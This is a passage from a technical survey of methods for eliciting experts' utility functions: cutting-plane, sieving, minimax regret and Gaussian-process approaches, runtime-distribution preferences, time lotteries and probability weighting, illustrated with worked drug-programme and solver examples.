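Cutting-plane methods look for boundaries of that kind. The version that Zilberstein and colleagues use finds the analytic centre of the remaining set, which is the point that maximises the product of its margins on all the constraints. It then constructs two profiles that would be equally good if the weights at the centre were correct, and that differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. The method works well in practice, but nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need, and it can stall when the analyst wants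 high accuracy.

Iterative sieving does have such a bound. Zilberstein and colleagues adapted the method from an optimisation algorithm by Cohen-Addad and colleagues. Among all profiles of length one (those whose squared scores add up to 1), the best profile under a linear utility points in the same direction as the weights, so the method can find the weights by searching for the expert's favourite profile.

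The algorithm starts with a grid of candidate profiles fine enough that at least one is close to the expert's favourite. It draws a random sample, which the expert ranks through pairwise comparisons. The ranking also implies the results of comparisons she was never asked to make. If she prefers y to b, she must also prefer y to any profile that lies in the same direction from y as b but twice as far away. Together, such inferences eliminate on average at least half of the candidates in each round. The algorithm repeats this until only a few remain, and the expert picks the best.

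Sieving from scratch takes many questions while the candidates are still spread out. The hybrid algorithm of Zilberstein and colleagues therefore begins with a fixed number of cutting-plane questions. It then takes the candidate closest to the centre of the remaining weights, deletes every other candidate that could not beat it under any of those weights, and sieves the rest. For six features and an error of at most 0.05, the grid contains millions of profiles, but a computer can filter them in seconds.

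These methods estimate the weights. Minimax regret, which Boutilier and colleagues developed for preference elicitation, is instead used to make a good decision. A policy's regret is the utility lost by choosing it over the best available policy. The analyst picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all the weights consistent with the answers so far. Suppose three policies are available after the three questions above. For a linear utility, a policy's maximum regret always occurs at a corner of the remaining set of weights, so the analyst only has to check the four corners.

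| Policy | Deaths score | Survival score | Wait score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The expert's regret from policy R is at most 0.06. If that is acceptable, the analyst can stop, although the weights are still quite uncertain. But this bound holds only for these three policies, and R's regret may be much larger if a fourth becomes available. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted a utility function they could reuse as policies change, so for their comparison they calculated regret over all profiles of length one. Regret then equals half the squared distance between the estimated and true weights, with both scaled to length one. To get within 0.05 of the true weights, the method must reduce regret to 0.00125.

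A Bayesian method assigns probabilities to the possible utility functions and updates them after each answer. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proposes choosing questions by their value, which is how much the answer would improve the decision on average. A question that could not change the decision has no value. Suppose the analyst thinks the weights are equally likely to be (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Without further information, her best choice is P, with an average utility of 0.595. If a question would reveal the true weights, she could choose Q in the first case (0.65) and P in the second (0.64), for an average of 0.645, so the question is worth 0.05.

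Bayesian methods also tolerate mistakes, because a surprising answer makes some weights less probable without ruling them out. But their performance depends on the initial probabilities and the assumed pattern of mistakes. They can require a lot of computation and generally provide no worst-case guarantee.

### Question counts and noisy answers

To estimate d weights to within a distance ε, any method has to distinguish roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) possibilities, and Q answers can distinguish at most 3^Q. The number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to d·log(1/ε). With six features and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 14 questions if we ignore a constant factor, and halving the error adds only about three more. Because each good question shrinks the remaining set by a constant proportion, a few dozen answers can narrow the possibilities greatly.

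Zilberstein and colleagues tested the methods on simulated respondents with six features, using 20 random weight vectors for each accuracy target and at most 250 questions. They also tested attribute-wise binary search, an algorithm by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik whose bound is close to the theoretical minimum.

| Method | Growth in questions (proven bound) | Questions in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
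| Random questions | None | Target not reached within 250 |
| Cutting-plane | None | Up to about 50 |
| Minimax regret | None | More than the hybrid |
| Iterative sieving | d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε)), on average | Over 100 for high accuracy |
| Hybrid | The same, plus the fixed opening questions | Fewer than the four methods above |
| Attribute-wise binary search | d·log(d/ε) | About the same as the hybrid |

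The hybrid and binary search had similar errors until the answers became noisy. In the noisy test, a simulated respondent misjudged the difference between two profiles by a random amount of up to δ. Binary search lost the most accuracy as δ grew, and the hybrid's error was 30% smaller than binary search's. The largest δ was 0.1. For an expert who gives waiting-list deaths a weight of 0.5, this is like misjudging the death rate by up to 0.8 percentage points.

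At that level of noise, the cutting-plane and hybrid methods had errors below 0.35. Zilberstein and colleagues call this graceful degradation, but an error of 0.35 would be serious. With three features, it is about the distance between weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and equal weights, after both are scaled to length one. An analyst with an error that large would have lost most of what the expert said about her priorities.

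Noise is especially harmful in sieving because an inference that adds up many comparisons also adds up their errors. Zilberstein and colleagues show how to limit this by rejecting inferences that depend too heavily on the answers, but the algorithm then eliminates fewer candidates per round, and the bound on the number of questions may no longer hold.

Real experts may also differ from the simulated respondents, who all had linear utilities and made only random errors. A framing effect or a preference for certainty would push many answers in the same direction, and asking more questions would not average out that bias. The simulated question counts seem realistic, since participants in the later human study needed about 40 questions on average.

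### Estimating a curve from a few points

A linear utility treats every additional year of delay as equally bad. To get a curve instead, the analyst can ask about several points, using the question formats from the previous section, and then fill in the gaps. This is usually done by drawing straight lines between the points or fitting a standard formula, such as a power or exponential function.

Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2020), in *GaSPing for Utility*, use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. It treats the utilities at any set of amounts as jointly normally distributed, with a correlation that falls as the amounts move apart. In their version, the correlation at distance s is

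c(s) = (1 + √5·s/γ + 5s²/(3γ²))·exp(−√5·s/γ),

where γ controls how quickly the correlation fades and the software estimates it from the answers. The best estimate passes exactly through the known points if the answers are consistent, and the uncertainty grows between them. If the answers are inconsistent, the analyst adds a noise term so that the curve only has to pass nearby. The curves are smooth, so she can also calculate how averse to risk the expert is at each amount. Straight-line interpolation doesn't allow this because all the bending happens at the corners.

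Gu and colleagues first tested the Gaussian process on invented curves. With a utility proportional to x^0.7 and seven exact points, its typical error (root mean square) was about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.003 for straight lines and 0.024 for an exponential formula. Most of the advantage over straight lines disappeared with noise. With ten points and a typical error of 0.005 in each answer, the Gaussian process had an error of 0.003 and straight lines 0.004. The Gaussian process was still much better at identifying the overall shape from noisy answers. Straight lines usually led the analyst to misclassify a uniformly cautious curve as a mixture of caution and risk-seeking.

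The results for real people were less striking. Gu and colleagues used data from 48 people, hid some of each person's assessed points and predicted them from the rest. The Gaussian process had a mean squared error 8% lower than straight lines for losses and 10% lower for gains. Its error was roughly a third or more below that of power and exponential formulas. Whether to use such a formula therefore matters more than the choice between a Gaussian process and straight lines.

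The method doesn't require the estimated utility curve to keep rising, so the curve may dip between two points and give a better outcome a lower utility than a worse one. An optimiser could exploit such a dip. Gu and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Splitting the range of possible utilities

The Gaussian process works with whatever points the analyst already has. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) study how to choose the questions. They scale the amounts from 0 to 1 and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. They assume that the expert follows expected utility, never answers wrongly, prefers more to less and is averse to risk, and that the slope of her utility curve never exceeds a known limit L.

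At every amount, the remaining curves have a highest and a lowest possible utility. The method finds the amount r where the gap between these two utilities is widest, then asks the expert to choose between r for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. It sets the gamble's probability of the best outcome at the middle of the gap, so either answer halves the gap at r.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the first step with L = 10. The lowest possible curve is the straight line from 0 to 1. The highest curve rises at slope 10 until it reaches a utility of 1 at r = 0.1, then stays flat. The gap between them is widest at 0.1, where the utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the expert chooses between 0.1 for certain and a 55% chance of the best outcome. If she takes the certain amount, her utility there must be at least 0.55, and the area between the curves falls by half. An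 older method picks r at random. If it picked 0.7, where the utility could range from 0.7 to 1, taking the certain amount would reduce the area by only a sixth.

Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining curves eventually converge on the true one, but the guaranteed rate is too slow to be useful in an interview. With L = 10, it takes about 4,400 questions to guarantee that every remaining curve is within 0.1 of the true one. In simulations of 50 questions, their method shrank the remaining set faster than two random methods and a rival geometric method did. With some of the rivals, the highest remaining curve stayed unchanged for the first 20 questions because many of the answers could not rule it out. The new method took 250 seconds to generate 40 questions, compared with 4 to 8 seconds for the random methods and at least 18 minutes for the geometric one. It also did better than the random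 methods for an S-shaped curve, which represents a person who is cautious about gains and seeks risk to avoid losses. In that case, the analyst has to know beforehand where gains begin.

These simulated respondents all answered without error. In a real interview, one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true curve and make later questions less useful, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Every question also compares a gamble with a sure outcome, the format in which Wakker and Deneffe found inflated utilities. If people distort probabilities consistently, the maximum utility split method will still converge, but on the distorted curve. Points from the tradeoff method would be less vulnerable to this bias, and the Gaussian process can use them because it doesn't depend on how the analyst obtained them.

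### One function, a distribution or a set

| Method | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Cutting-plane | A set of weights, with a central estimate |
| Iterative sieving and the hybrid | One set of weights, with a limit on the error |
| Minimax regret | A recommended policy, with a limit on the regret |
| Bayesian value of information | A probability distribution over utility functions |
| Gaussian process | A probability distribution over curves |
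| Maximum utility split | A set of curves, from which the analyst can pick one |

A single utility function is the easiest to optimise, but the optimiser will treat the estimated weights as exact. If they are within ε of the true weights, the policy chosen using them can fall short of the best policy by at most ε times the distance between the two policies' profiles. This limit holds only if the expert's utility is linear and her answers were right.

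A probability distribution over possible utility functions shows where the estimate is weak. The average function is enough to choose one policy now, because averaging a policy's utility over the possible functions gives the same result as evaluating the policy with the average function. The analyst can use the spread to decide whether another question is worth asking, and to notice when the optimiser favours outcomes far from any that the expert has assessed.

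A set of functions doesn't assign a probability to each one, so the optimiser needs an additional rule for choosing a policy. It can judge each policy by the least favourable function in the set, but this makes its choices too cautious when the set is large. It can also minimise the greatest regret or use one representative function. Chen and colleagues average the curves with the smallest and largest areas beneath them, because the first alone would make decisions too pessimistic and the second too optimistic.

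A designer who trains a system on that representative curve should keep the other curves in the set. If the trained policy still ranks above the alternatives under those curves, the choice of representative did not matter much. If the ranking changes, the analyst can ask the expert about the part of the curve that the ranking depends on.

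## How are preferences about timing represented?

Time differs from money because people can stop waiting. If a delivery firm has no route plan when the working day starts, it will send its drivers out anyway, so it doesn't matter to the firm how much longer the planning program would have needed. A utility function over dates has to take this into account. The best-developed treatment is *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023), which examines how to choose between computer programs that all give correct answers but take different amounts of time.

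### Why mean running time is a poor objective

Minimizing mean running time, the obvious objective, can conflict with people's preferences. Graham and colleagues give an example with 100 problems. Program A solves 99 of them in one second each and is still working on the last one after ten days. Program B works on every problem for ten days without solving any. Almost anyone would choose A. But A might need 100 years for the last problem, which would raise its mean to a year, while B might finish every problem just after ten days, for a mean of about ten days. If a bug keeps the long runs from ever finishing, both means are infinite and can't be used to rank the programs.

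Practitioners often stop each run at a cutoff time and average the capped running times. With a one-hour cutoff, a run that answers after 59 minutes scores almost the same as one that never answers. A common fix is to count an unfinished run as a multiple of the cutoff. The 2021 SAT Competition, a contest between programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, used a multiple of two. The multiple is arbitrary, and a program's score can improve just because the organisers allow more time. A run that needs 70 minutes counts as 120 under a one-hour cutoff and as 70 under an 80-minute one.

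### Six conditions and what follows from them

Graham and colleagues start from the user's preferences. Let t be the running time and κ the cutoff. Both can be random, since a program is faster on some problems than on others and the user may not know when she will have to stop. They assume six conditions. Transitivity, monotonicity and continuity carry over from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with programs in place of lotteries. The other three are:

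- Independence: if a running time of t is as good as some gamble for each cutoff, replacing every running time with its matching gamble leaves the program as good as before.
- Eagerness: a program that always takes t minutes is at least as good as one that never takes less, and at least as bad as one that never takes more.
- Relevance: an answer before the cutoff is strictly better than no answer by the cutoff.

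Independence does the job that substitutability did in the original theorem, while eagerness and relevance are specific to running time. For any t before the cutoff, continuity guarantees a probability p(t, κ) that makes a sure answer at t as good as the following gamble: an immediate answer with probability p(t, κ), and otherwise no answer by κ. From the cutoff onwards, p is 0. Graham and colleagues prove that a user who meets the six conditions ranks programs by

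E[p(t, κ)],

the average of p over the program's running times and the possible cutoffs. As before, only the scale and zero point of the utility are arbitrary. The function p starts at 1 for an immediate answer, never rises with t and stays above 0 until the cutoff.

Suppose an expert has a one-hour cutoff and is indifferent between a certain answer after 10 minutes and an 80% chance of an immediate one, so u(10) = 0.8. Her utility for an answer after one minute is 0.98. One program answers in one minute 90% of the time and never answers otherwise. By independence, we can replace each one-minute answer with a 98% chance of an immediate answer, so the program is as good as a 0.9 × 0.98 = 88.2% chance of an immediate answer. A program that always takes ten minutes is as good as an 80% chance. The expert should therefore choose the first program, even though its mean running time is infinite,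 unless its success rate falls below about 82%.

People violate independence in the Allais paradox. Graham and colleagues think the condition is more plausible for running times, because many violations come from people trying to avoid a terrible outcome, and a user can limit her loss by stopping the run. Users also see only the elapsed time, so they have no reason to care how the program's random steps are arranged. But stopping early doesn't help when the terrible outcome is having no answer. A dispatcher might prefer a program that always takes ten minutes to one that fails one morning in ten. If she still prefers it after seeing the arithmetic, her 0.8 was probably too low, or she values certainty in a way that no curve over running times can capture.

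### Shapes for known and unknown cutoffs

If the user knows the cutoff and doesn't mind waiting until then, her utility is 1 before the cutoff and 0 after it, and the best program is the one most likely to finish in time. If an answer earns v dollars, computing costs α dollars a minute and only money matters, then

p(t, κ) = (v + α(κ − t)) / (v + ακ).

If an answer is worth $50, each minute costs $1 and the cutoff is 60 minutes, an answer after ten minutes has a utility of 100/110, or 0.91. An answer just before the cutoff still has a utility of 0.45. Setting v, the answer's value, to 0 gives the capped mean, so the capped mean gives the answer no value.

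Often the user doesn't know the cutoff after which an answer is useless, because a client may lose patience or a server may fail. If she cares only about having the answer in time, the utility of an answer at time t is the probability that the cutoff comes later than t. Her utility can therefore decline smoothly over time even though she doesn't mind waiting.

Graham and colleagues recommend representing an unknown cutoff with the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least information beyond what the designer already knows, so its shape depends on that knowledge.

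| What the designer knows about the cutoff | Distribution | Utility of an answer at time t |
|---|---|---|
| It is never later than κ₀ | Uniform | 1 − t/κ₀ until κ₀, then 0 |
| Its mean is κ₀ | Exponential | e^(−t/κ₀) |
| It is at least κ₀, with a known average order of magnitude | Pareto | 1 until κ₀, then (κ₀/t)^α |
| It is equally likely to fall on either side of κ₀, with a known average order of magnitude on each side | Log-Laplace | 1 − ½(t/κ₀)^α until κ₀, then ½(κ₀/t)^α |
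| Its logarithm has a known mean and variance | Log-normal | An S-shaped curve that passes ½ at κ₀ |
| It is never later than κ₀ and has at most a small probability δ of coming before κ₁ | Piecewise uniform | A straight line from 1 to 1 − δ at κ₁, then a steeper one to 0 at κ₀ |

The exponent α controls how quickly utility falls. In the Pareto case with α = 1, doubling a running time that is already beyond κ₀ halves the utility.

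This default is sensible, but a designer can easily mistake it for the expert's view. Suppose an expert who doesn't know her cutoff gives a utility of 0.98 to an answer after one minute and 0.8 to an answer after ten. A uniform cutoff of up to 50 minutes fits both utilities exactly, and an exponential cutoff with a mean of 45 minutes fits them to two decimal places. At 50 minutes, the uniform curve gives a utility of 0 and the exponential curve gives 0.33, so asking her about 50 minutes would distinguish between them.

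Her 0.8 may also mean either that she minds a ten-minute delay or that she sees a 20% chance of having to stop before then. More reliable servers would remove the risk of stopping, but she would still mind the delay. It therefore seems better to ask her about a known cutoff and to estimate the distribution of cutoffs separately, from records if there are any.

### What the wrong shape costs

Graham and colleagues used data on minisat, a program that solves the kind of logical problem used in the SAT Competition, to test how much the shape of the utility function matters. The data covered 972 configurations on 20,118 problems. They found the best configuration for each of four utility functions, then scored it by all four. The highest score any configuration could achieve was 1.

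| True utility | Chosen for uniform | Chosen for exponential | Chosen for Pareto | Chosen for log-Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.976 | 0.705 |
| Exponential | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.995 |
| Pareto | 0.998 | 0.835 | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| Log-Laplace | 0.649 | 0.994 | 0.630 | 1.000 |

Confusing uniform with Pareto, or exponential with log-Laplace, lost at most 2.4% of the available utility. The other mistakes lost between 14% and 37%. The four functions also had different parameters, so some of the loss may come from misjudging how long the user can wait rather than the shape of the curve.

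For the second test, they rescored the solvers in the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition. Each utility function produced a different top three. The organisers had raised this difficulty in 2009, when they asked whether a solver that needs 1,000 seconds for 100 problems but also solves one more should beat a solver that needs 100 seconds for the same 100. They thought the answer depended on the user's application. A utility function is a way to state that dependence before the results are known.

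Expected utility is also easier to measure than mean running time. A rare run that lasts for years can dominate the mean, but it adds almost nothing to expected utility. To estimate a program's expected utility to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to make

m = ½·ln(2/δ)·((2 − ε)/ε)²

runs and stop each one when the utility of an answer has fallen to ε/2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 666 runs. With the 45-minute exponential curve, each run can stop after about 135 minutes. The guarantee holds even for a program with an infinite mean, and procedures that search for the best program can rely on it too.

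The theory extends to answers of varying quality. The reference gamble is then between the best possible answer immediately and a default answer at the cutoff, and the expert must say how she trades quality against time. Utilities over two times, such as a patient's time to response and time to toxicity, also require questions about combinations of the two.

### Why discounting favours random dates

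The exponential curve in the table is also the usual way to discount future rewards in economics, where it is written e^(−rt) with a discount rate r. Designers may not expect that it favors a random date over a certain date with the same mean. With r = 0.1 per day, a result that is certain to arrive on day 10 has a utility of e^(−1) = 0.37. In a time lottery, the result is certain and only its date is random. A lottery that gives day 0 or day 20 with equal probability also has a mean of day 10, but its expected utility is (1 + 0.14)/2 = 0.57. A system with this objective would choose the lottery even over a result that is certain to arrive on day 6, which has a utility of 0.55.

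This objective favours gambles on timing only because of the curvature of its discount curve. The first ten days of delay reduce a result's value by 0.63 and the next ten by only 0.23, so an early result gains more than an equally late one loses. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"*, prove that someone who maximises expected discounted utility always likes such gambles at least as much as their mean dates if and only if the discount curve is convex, meaning that it falls ever more slowly. They also prove that no discount curve can produce the opposite attitude at every date. Such a curve would have to fall at least as fast in each period as in the one before, so it would eventually drop below zero, and discount factors must be positive.

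This proof requires dates to go on forever. If there is a deadline, the curve can bend the other way until then. Suppose a program must answer within an hour and there is at most a 10% chance of having to stop in the first 50 minutes. The piecewise curve then gives utilities of 0.92 at 40 minutes, 0.9 at 50 and 0 at 60. A sure 50 minutes is far better than an even chance of 40 or 60, which averages 0.46. So whether an expert should like random dates depends partly on whether she has a deadline, and a designer who uses a constant discount rate is assuming that she doesn't.

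### What people choose

DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, offered people time lotteries with real rewards. Almost every subject preferred the sure date to a random one at least once, which expected discounted utility rules out. Pan (2022) reports in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* that most of the experiment's 196 subjects chose the sure date in most questions, which is hard to explain as occasional mistakes by people who like random dates.

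Not everyone dislikes random dates. Pan notes that laboratory subjects have sometimes chosen the random date, and two earlier surveys had conflicting results. Most of the business owners and managers surveyed by Chesson and Viscusi took the random date, while the 146 managers surveyed by Onay and Öncüler tended to prefer the sure one. A designer therefore can't infer an expert's attitude from the average person's and will have to ask the expert.

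DeJarnette and colleagues' main result is that aversion to random dates conflicts with another plausible preference, which they call stochastic impatience. Suppose someone has an even chance of winning either of two prizes, one arriving early and the other late. Stochastic impatience means that she would prefer the larger prize to be the early one.

Invented numbers show where the conflict comes from. Suppose she finds $80 today exactly as good as $100 on day 10.

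1. By stochastic impatience, an even chance of $100 today or $80 on day 10 is at least as good as an even chance of $80 today or $100 on day 10.
2. Both results of the latter gamble are exactly as good as $100 on day 10, so the gamble is too.
3. Now delay the original pair by ten days. If her impatience doesn't increase with delay, $100 on day 20 is at least as good as $80 on day 10.
4. Replace $80 on day 10 with $100 on day 20 in the better gamble from step 1. An even chance of $100 today or on day 20 must therefore be at least as good as $100 on day 10.

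She has to accept the time lottery, and the argument doesn't use a discount rate. DeJarnette and colleagues prove the result for a very broad class of models, including many that allow probability weighting. Pan extends a local version of the result, which covers small differences in date, to more models.

Step 3 assumes no future bias. Someone with a deadline on day 15 would reject this assumption, because $80 on day 10 is useful to her and $100 on day 20 is not. Pan proves that aversion to random dates and stochastic impatience can coexist, even under expected utility, if some future bias is allowed. The evidence on future bias is mixed. Several experiments found that people became more patient when both rewards moved further away, while others found the reverse, especially for short delays. In a project with a real deadline, though, the deadline itself can explain future bias.

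### Models that allow aversion to random dates

DeJarnette and colleagues discuss one solution that keeps stochastic impatience but gives up independence across periods. In the dynamic ordinal certainty equivalent model, the analyst converts each day's uncertain payment into an equally good sure amount, then discounts those amounts. Suppose someone finds a 50% chance of $100 on a given day as good as $25. With r = 0.1, the lottery between day 0 and day 20 is worth 25 + 25 × 0.135 = 28.4, compared with 100 × 0.368 = 36.8 for the sure day 10. The model correctly ranks the sure day higher, but it has a serious defect as an AI system's objective. Because it evaluates each day separately, a policy that always delivers one result on one of the two days scores the same as a policy that tosses a fresh coin on each day and may deliver nothing.

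DeJarnette and colleagues' other solution gives up stochastic impatience. It evaluates a lottery by

E[φ(e^(−rt)·u(x))],

where x is the prize and φ is a rising curve that adds aversion to risk. If φ(z) = −1/z and u(x) = 1, the sure day 10 scores −2.7 and the lottery scores −4.2, so the sure date wins. The same person would rather have a large prize come late and a small one early than the reverse, because she wants to avoid getting a small prize late. This may be a reasonable form of insurance. Pan's model has the same form but replaces e^(−rt) with a more general discount function D(t), so that part of the aversion can come from future bias. Then φ doesn't have to bend so much, and stochastic impatience can survive.

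Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, take another approach and value a fixed reward x at a random time T as u(x)·e^(−rΦ(T)), where Φ(T) is the sure date that is as good as T. They assume that earlier is better and that adding the same independent delay to two options never reverses the preference between them. They prove that Φ must then be a weighted average of terms of the form

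K_a(T) = (1/a)·ln E[e^(aT)].

A coin toss between day 0 and day 20 is as good as a certain day 5.7 when a = −0.1, which is ordinary discounting, and as good as a certain day 14.3 when a = 0.1. Someone who puts half the weight on each value of a finds the toss as good as day 10. She would prefer a 10% chance of day 0 and a 90% chance of day 20 to their mean of day 18, but she would prefer the mean of day 2 to a 90% chance of day 0 and a 10% chance of day 20. The same formula can therefore represent both seeking and avoiding risk about timing, depending on the lottery.

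The model also helps when several experts disagree. Averaging their discounted utilities makes the group disproportionately impatient about the near future, even if each expert has a constant discount rate. Mu and colleagues show that averaging the experts' equivalent dates avoids this and still respects any preference they all share. If one expert considers a random date equivalent to day 8 and another considers it equivalent to day 14, the group uses day 11. But the model covers only lotteries with a fixed reward, so it doesn't determine how to treat a policy that might be early and disastrous or late and safe.

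For most objectives, an interviewer can elicit preferences about timing more simply, without choosing a discount rate. Pan's formula and the version with φ both average a utility defined on single outcomes, so engineers can estimate them from samples in the same way as running-time utility. When only the date varies, both reduce to a curve u(t) that can bend in either direction, and the interviewer can elicit that curve, as Graham and colleagues define it, with gambles. Measuring how an expert trades sure rewards at different dates, fitting a discount rate, and then averaging the discounted values over random dates is a risky shortcut, because her answers about sure dates don't reveal φ.

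An interviewer can also use a time lottery to check an elicited curve. The drug expert gave utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 to success after one, five and twelve years. A lottery with a 64% chance of success after one year and a 36% chance of success after twelve has a mean of about five years and an expected utility of 0.82, so she should slightly prefer it to certain success after five years. If she firmly prefers the certain date, the interviewer should review the earlier answers before anyone optimises the curve. The expert may have misjudged one of the gambles, or a fixed date may be valuable because other people can plan around it, in which case the description of the outcome should include that benefit.

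## How are preferences about risk separated from the value of outcomes?

The drug expert's utility of 0.8 for success after five years combines her attitude to delay with her attitude to risk. Expected utility does not require separating the two. But if her reaction to risk depends on the probabilities involved, a utility measured with one gamble will mispredict her choices in another. A system using that utility may also act on a misjudged probability as if it were a fact about what patients are worth.

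### Three explanations for one answer

Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two drug programmes. One is certain to cure 776 patients. The other has a 90% chance of curing 1,000 and otherwise cures nobody. The gamble cures 900 patients on average, yet the ministry's expert finds the two programmes equally good.

Expected utility theory attributes her caution to the curvature of u. If u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1, her answer implies that u(776) = 0.90, which fits the curve u(x) = (x/1000)^0.4155. On this account, going from 776 cures to 1,000 adds only a tenth of the total utility, which is strange if she believes every patient matters equally.

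Rank-dependent utility can keep u straight and bend the probabilities instead. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use the weighting function

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

With γ = 1, the function leaves probabilities unchanged. With γ = 0.61, a value based on Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, it raises probabilities below about 37% and lowers those above. A 1% chance counts as 7.9% and a 90% chance as 77.6%. The gamble is then worth 0.776 × 1,000 = 776 patients, which matches her answer without any curvature.

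For more than two outcomes, the analyst lists them from best to worst and gives outcome i the weight

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The value of the option is the sum of πᵢ·u(xᵢ). Results are ranked to avoid a problem with earlier theories, which applied w to each probability separately. Wakker and Deneffe note that this violates basic principles such as always preferring a better set of results. For example, suppose a lottery has ten possible results between 890 and 899 patients, each with a 10% chance. Because w(0.1) is 0.19, separate weighting would value the lottery at about 1,700 patients and rank it above a guaranteed 1,000. Rank-dependent weights prevent this because they always add up to 1.

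Cumulative prospect theory adds a reference point to rank-dependent weighting. The expert counts results above it as gains and results below it as losses, and losses weigh more:

v(x) = x^α for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for losses.

Tversky and Kahneman's values are 0.88 for α and η and 2.25 for λ. Suppose the existing drug cures 500 patients and the expert takes that as her reference point. The gamble now offers a gain of 500 or a loss of 500. With λ = 2.25 and no other distortion, its value is 0.9 × 500 − 2.25 × 0.1 × 500 = 337.5, so it is as good as 500 + 337.5 ≈ 838 certain cures. Loss aversion alone would therefore account for half of the gap between 900 and 776. If she counted from zero, no outcome would be a loss and loss aversion would have no effect. This is one way the description of an outcome can change the answer.

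Tail measures look at the worst part of the distribution. Conditional value at risk is the average cost in the worst share η of cases. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, write it for a random cost Z as

AV@R_η(Z) = min over r of { r + E[max(Z − r, 0)]/η }.

If loss is the number of patients left uncured, the gamble's mean loss in the worst tenth of outcomes is 1,000. An expert who cares about both the average and the tail might give a weight of 0.862 to the mean number of cures and 0.138 to the mean number of cures in the worst tenth. She would value the gamble at 0.862 × 900 + 0.138 × 0 ≈ 776 cures.

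Such mixtures are spectral risk measures, which take a weighted average of all possible outcomes and give each outcome at least as much weight as any better one. They are a special case of rank-dependent weighting that allows only caution. The function w above is more flexible because it also exaggerates small chances of a very good result.

### An Allais-type choice

The independence axiom requires that if an expert prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, as long as the other 90% is the same in both cases. The axiom follows from the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

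To test it, suppose the safe programme now cures 800 patients. The expert first chooses between curing 800 for certain and a 90% chance of curing 1,000. She then chooses again with both chances divided by ten, between a 10% chance of curing 800 and a 9% chance of curing 1,000.

| Explanation | Certain 800 | 90% chance of 1,000 | 10% chance of 800 | 9% chance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.0911 | 0.0900 |
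| Weighted probabilities | 800 | 776 | 152 | 181 |
| Mean and worst tenth | 800 | 776 | 69 | 78 |

With a curved utility, the expert chooses the 800-patient programme both times, because dividing both sides by ten doesn't change their order. With weighted probabilities she switches, because the step from 90% to certainty matters a lot to her, whereas 9% and 10% feel much the same. The tail measure also produces a switch, but for a different reason. In the first pair, the certain programme cures 800 patients even in the worst tenth of cases. In the second pair, neither programme cures anyone in the worst tenth, so they differ only in their means.

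Rank-dependent utility, cumulative prospect theory and conditional value at risk can therefore all violate independence. Loss aversion alone doesn't if the reference point stays fixed, because it only puts a kink in the utility curve. It does violate independence if the expert's reference point changes with the options offered, for instance if a guaranteed 800 makes her regard anything less as a loss.

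### Why the answers don't identify the explanation

The same answer fits different pairs of utility and probability weighting. The expert was indifferent when the gamble's probability was 90%, so u(776) is 0.90 if she takes that probability at face value, about 0.78 if she weights it with γ = 0.61, and 0.72 with γ = 0.5, the value Tung and colleagues use for a strongly risk-sensitive person. The drug expert's utility of 0.8 for success after five years would fall to 0.67 with γ = 0.61.

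More answers of the same type don't solve the problem. Let p(x) be the probability at which the expert is indifferent between x cures for certain and a gamble between 1,000 and none. Every answer gives one equation,

u(x) = w(p(x)).

Even an analyst who knew p(x) for every x could choose any weighting function that rises from 0 to 1 and find a utility function that fits perfectly, because p(x) is the only observed curve and the weighting and utility functions are both unknown.

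Analysts often avoid this problem by assuming a formula for each curve. The three explanations then imply very different numbers of certain cures that would be as good as other chances of curing 1,000.

| Explanation | 90% chance | 50% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility, (x/1000)^0.4155 | 776 | 189 | Less than 1 |
| Weighted probabilities, γ = 0.61 | 776 | 449 | 79 |
| Mean and worst tenth | 776 | 431 | 9 |

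If she answers 449 and 79, the weighting formula looks right. But expected utility could still hold with a more complicated utility curve, one that passes through u(79) = 0.01, u(449) = 0.5 and u(776) = 0.9. Ruling that out takes a different kind of question, such as the Allais-type pair, where no utility curve can produce the switch.

The tradeoff method is a more systematic solution, because the utility function u can be derived from its answers whatever the weighting function w is. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the analyst can then use u to recover w. If rank-dependent utility is the whole explanation, the average probability equivalents in their data on length of life give rough estimates of w: about 0.25 at a probability of 0.535, 0.5 at 0.698 and 0.75 at 0.875. The formula with γ = 0.61 gives 0.47, 0.59 and 0.75 for the same probabilities.

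Standard probability weighting therefore explains the highest answer well but little of the excess caution in the lowest. The comparison is crude because it uses averages from a small group. Wakker and Deneffe plausibly suggest that the remaining caution arises because people who must answer with a probability pay more attention to probabilities, which may make them dislike the risky option more than they would in a plain choice. If so, correcting probability equivalents with a published weighting curve will leave some of the bias in place.

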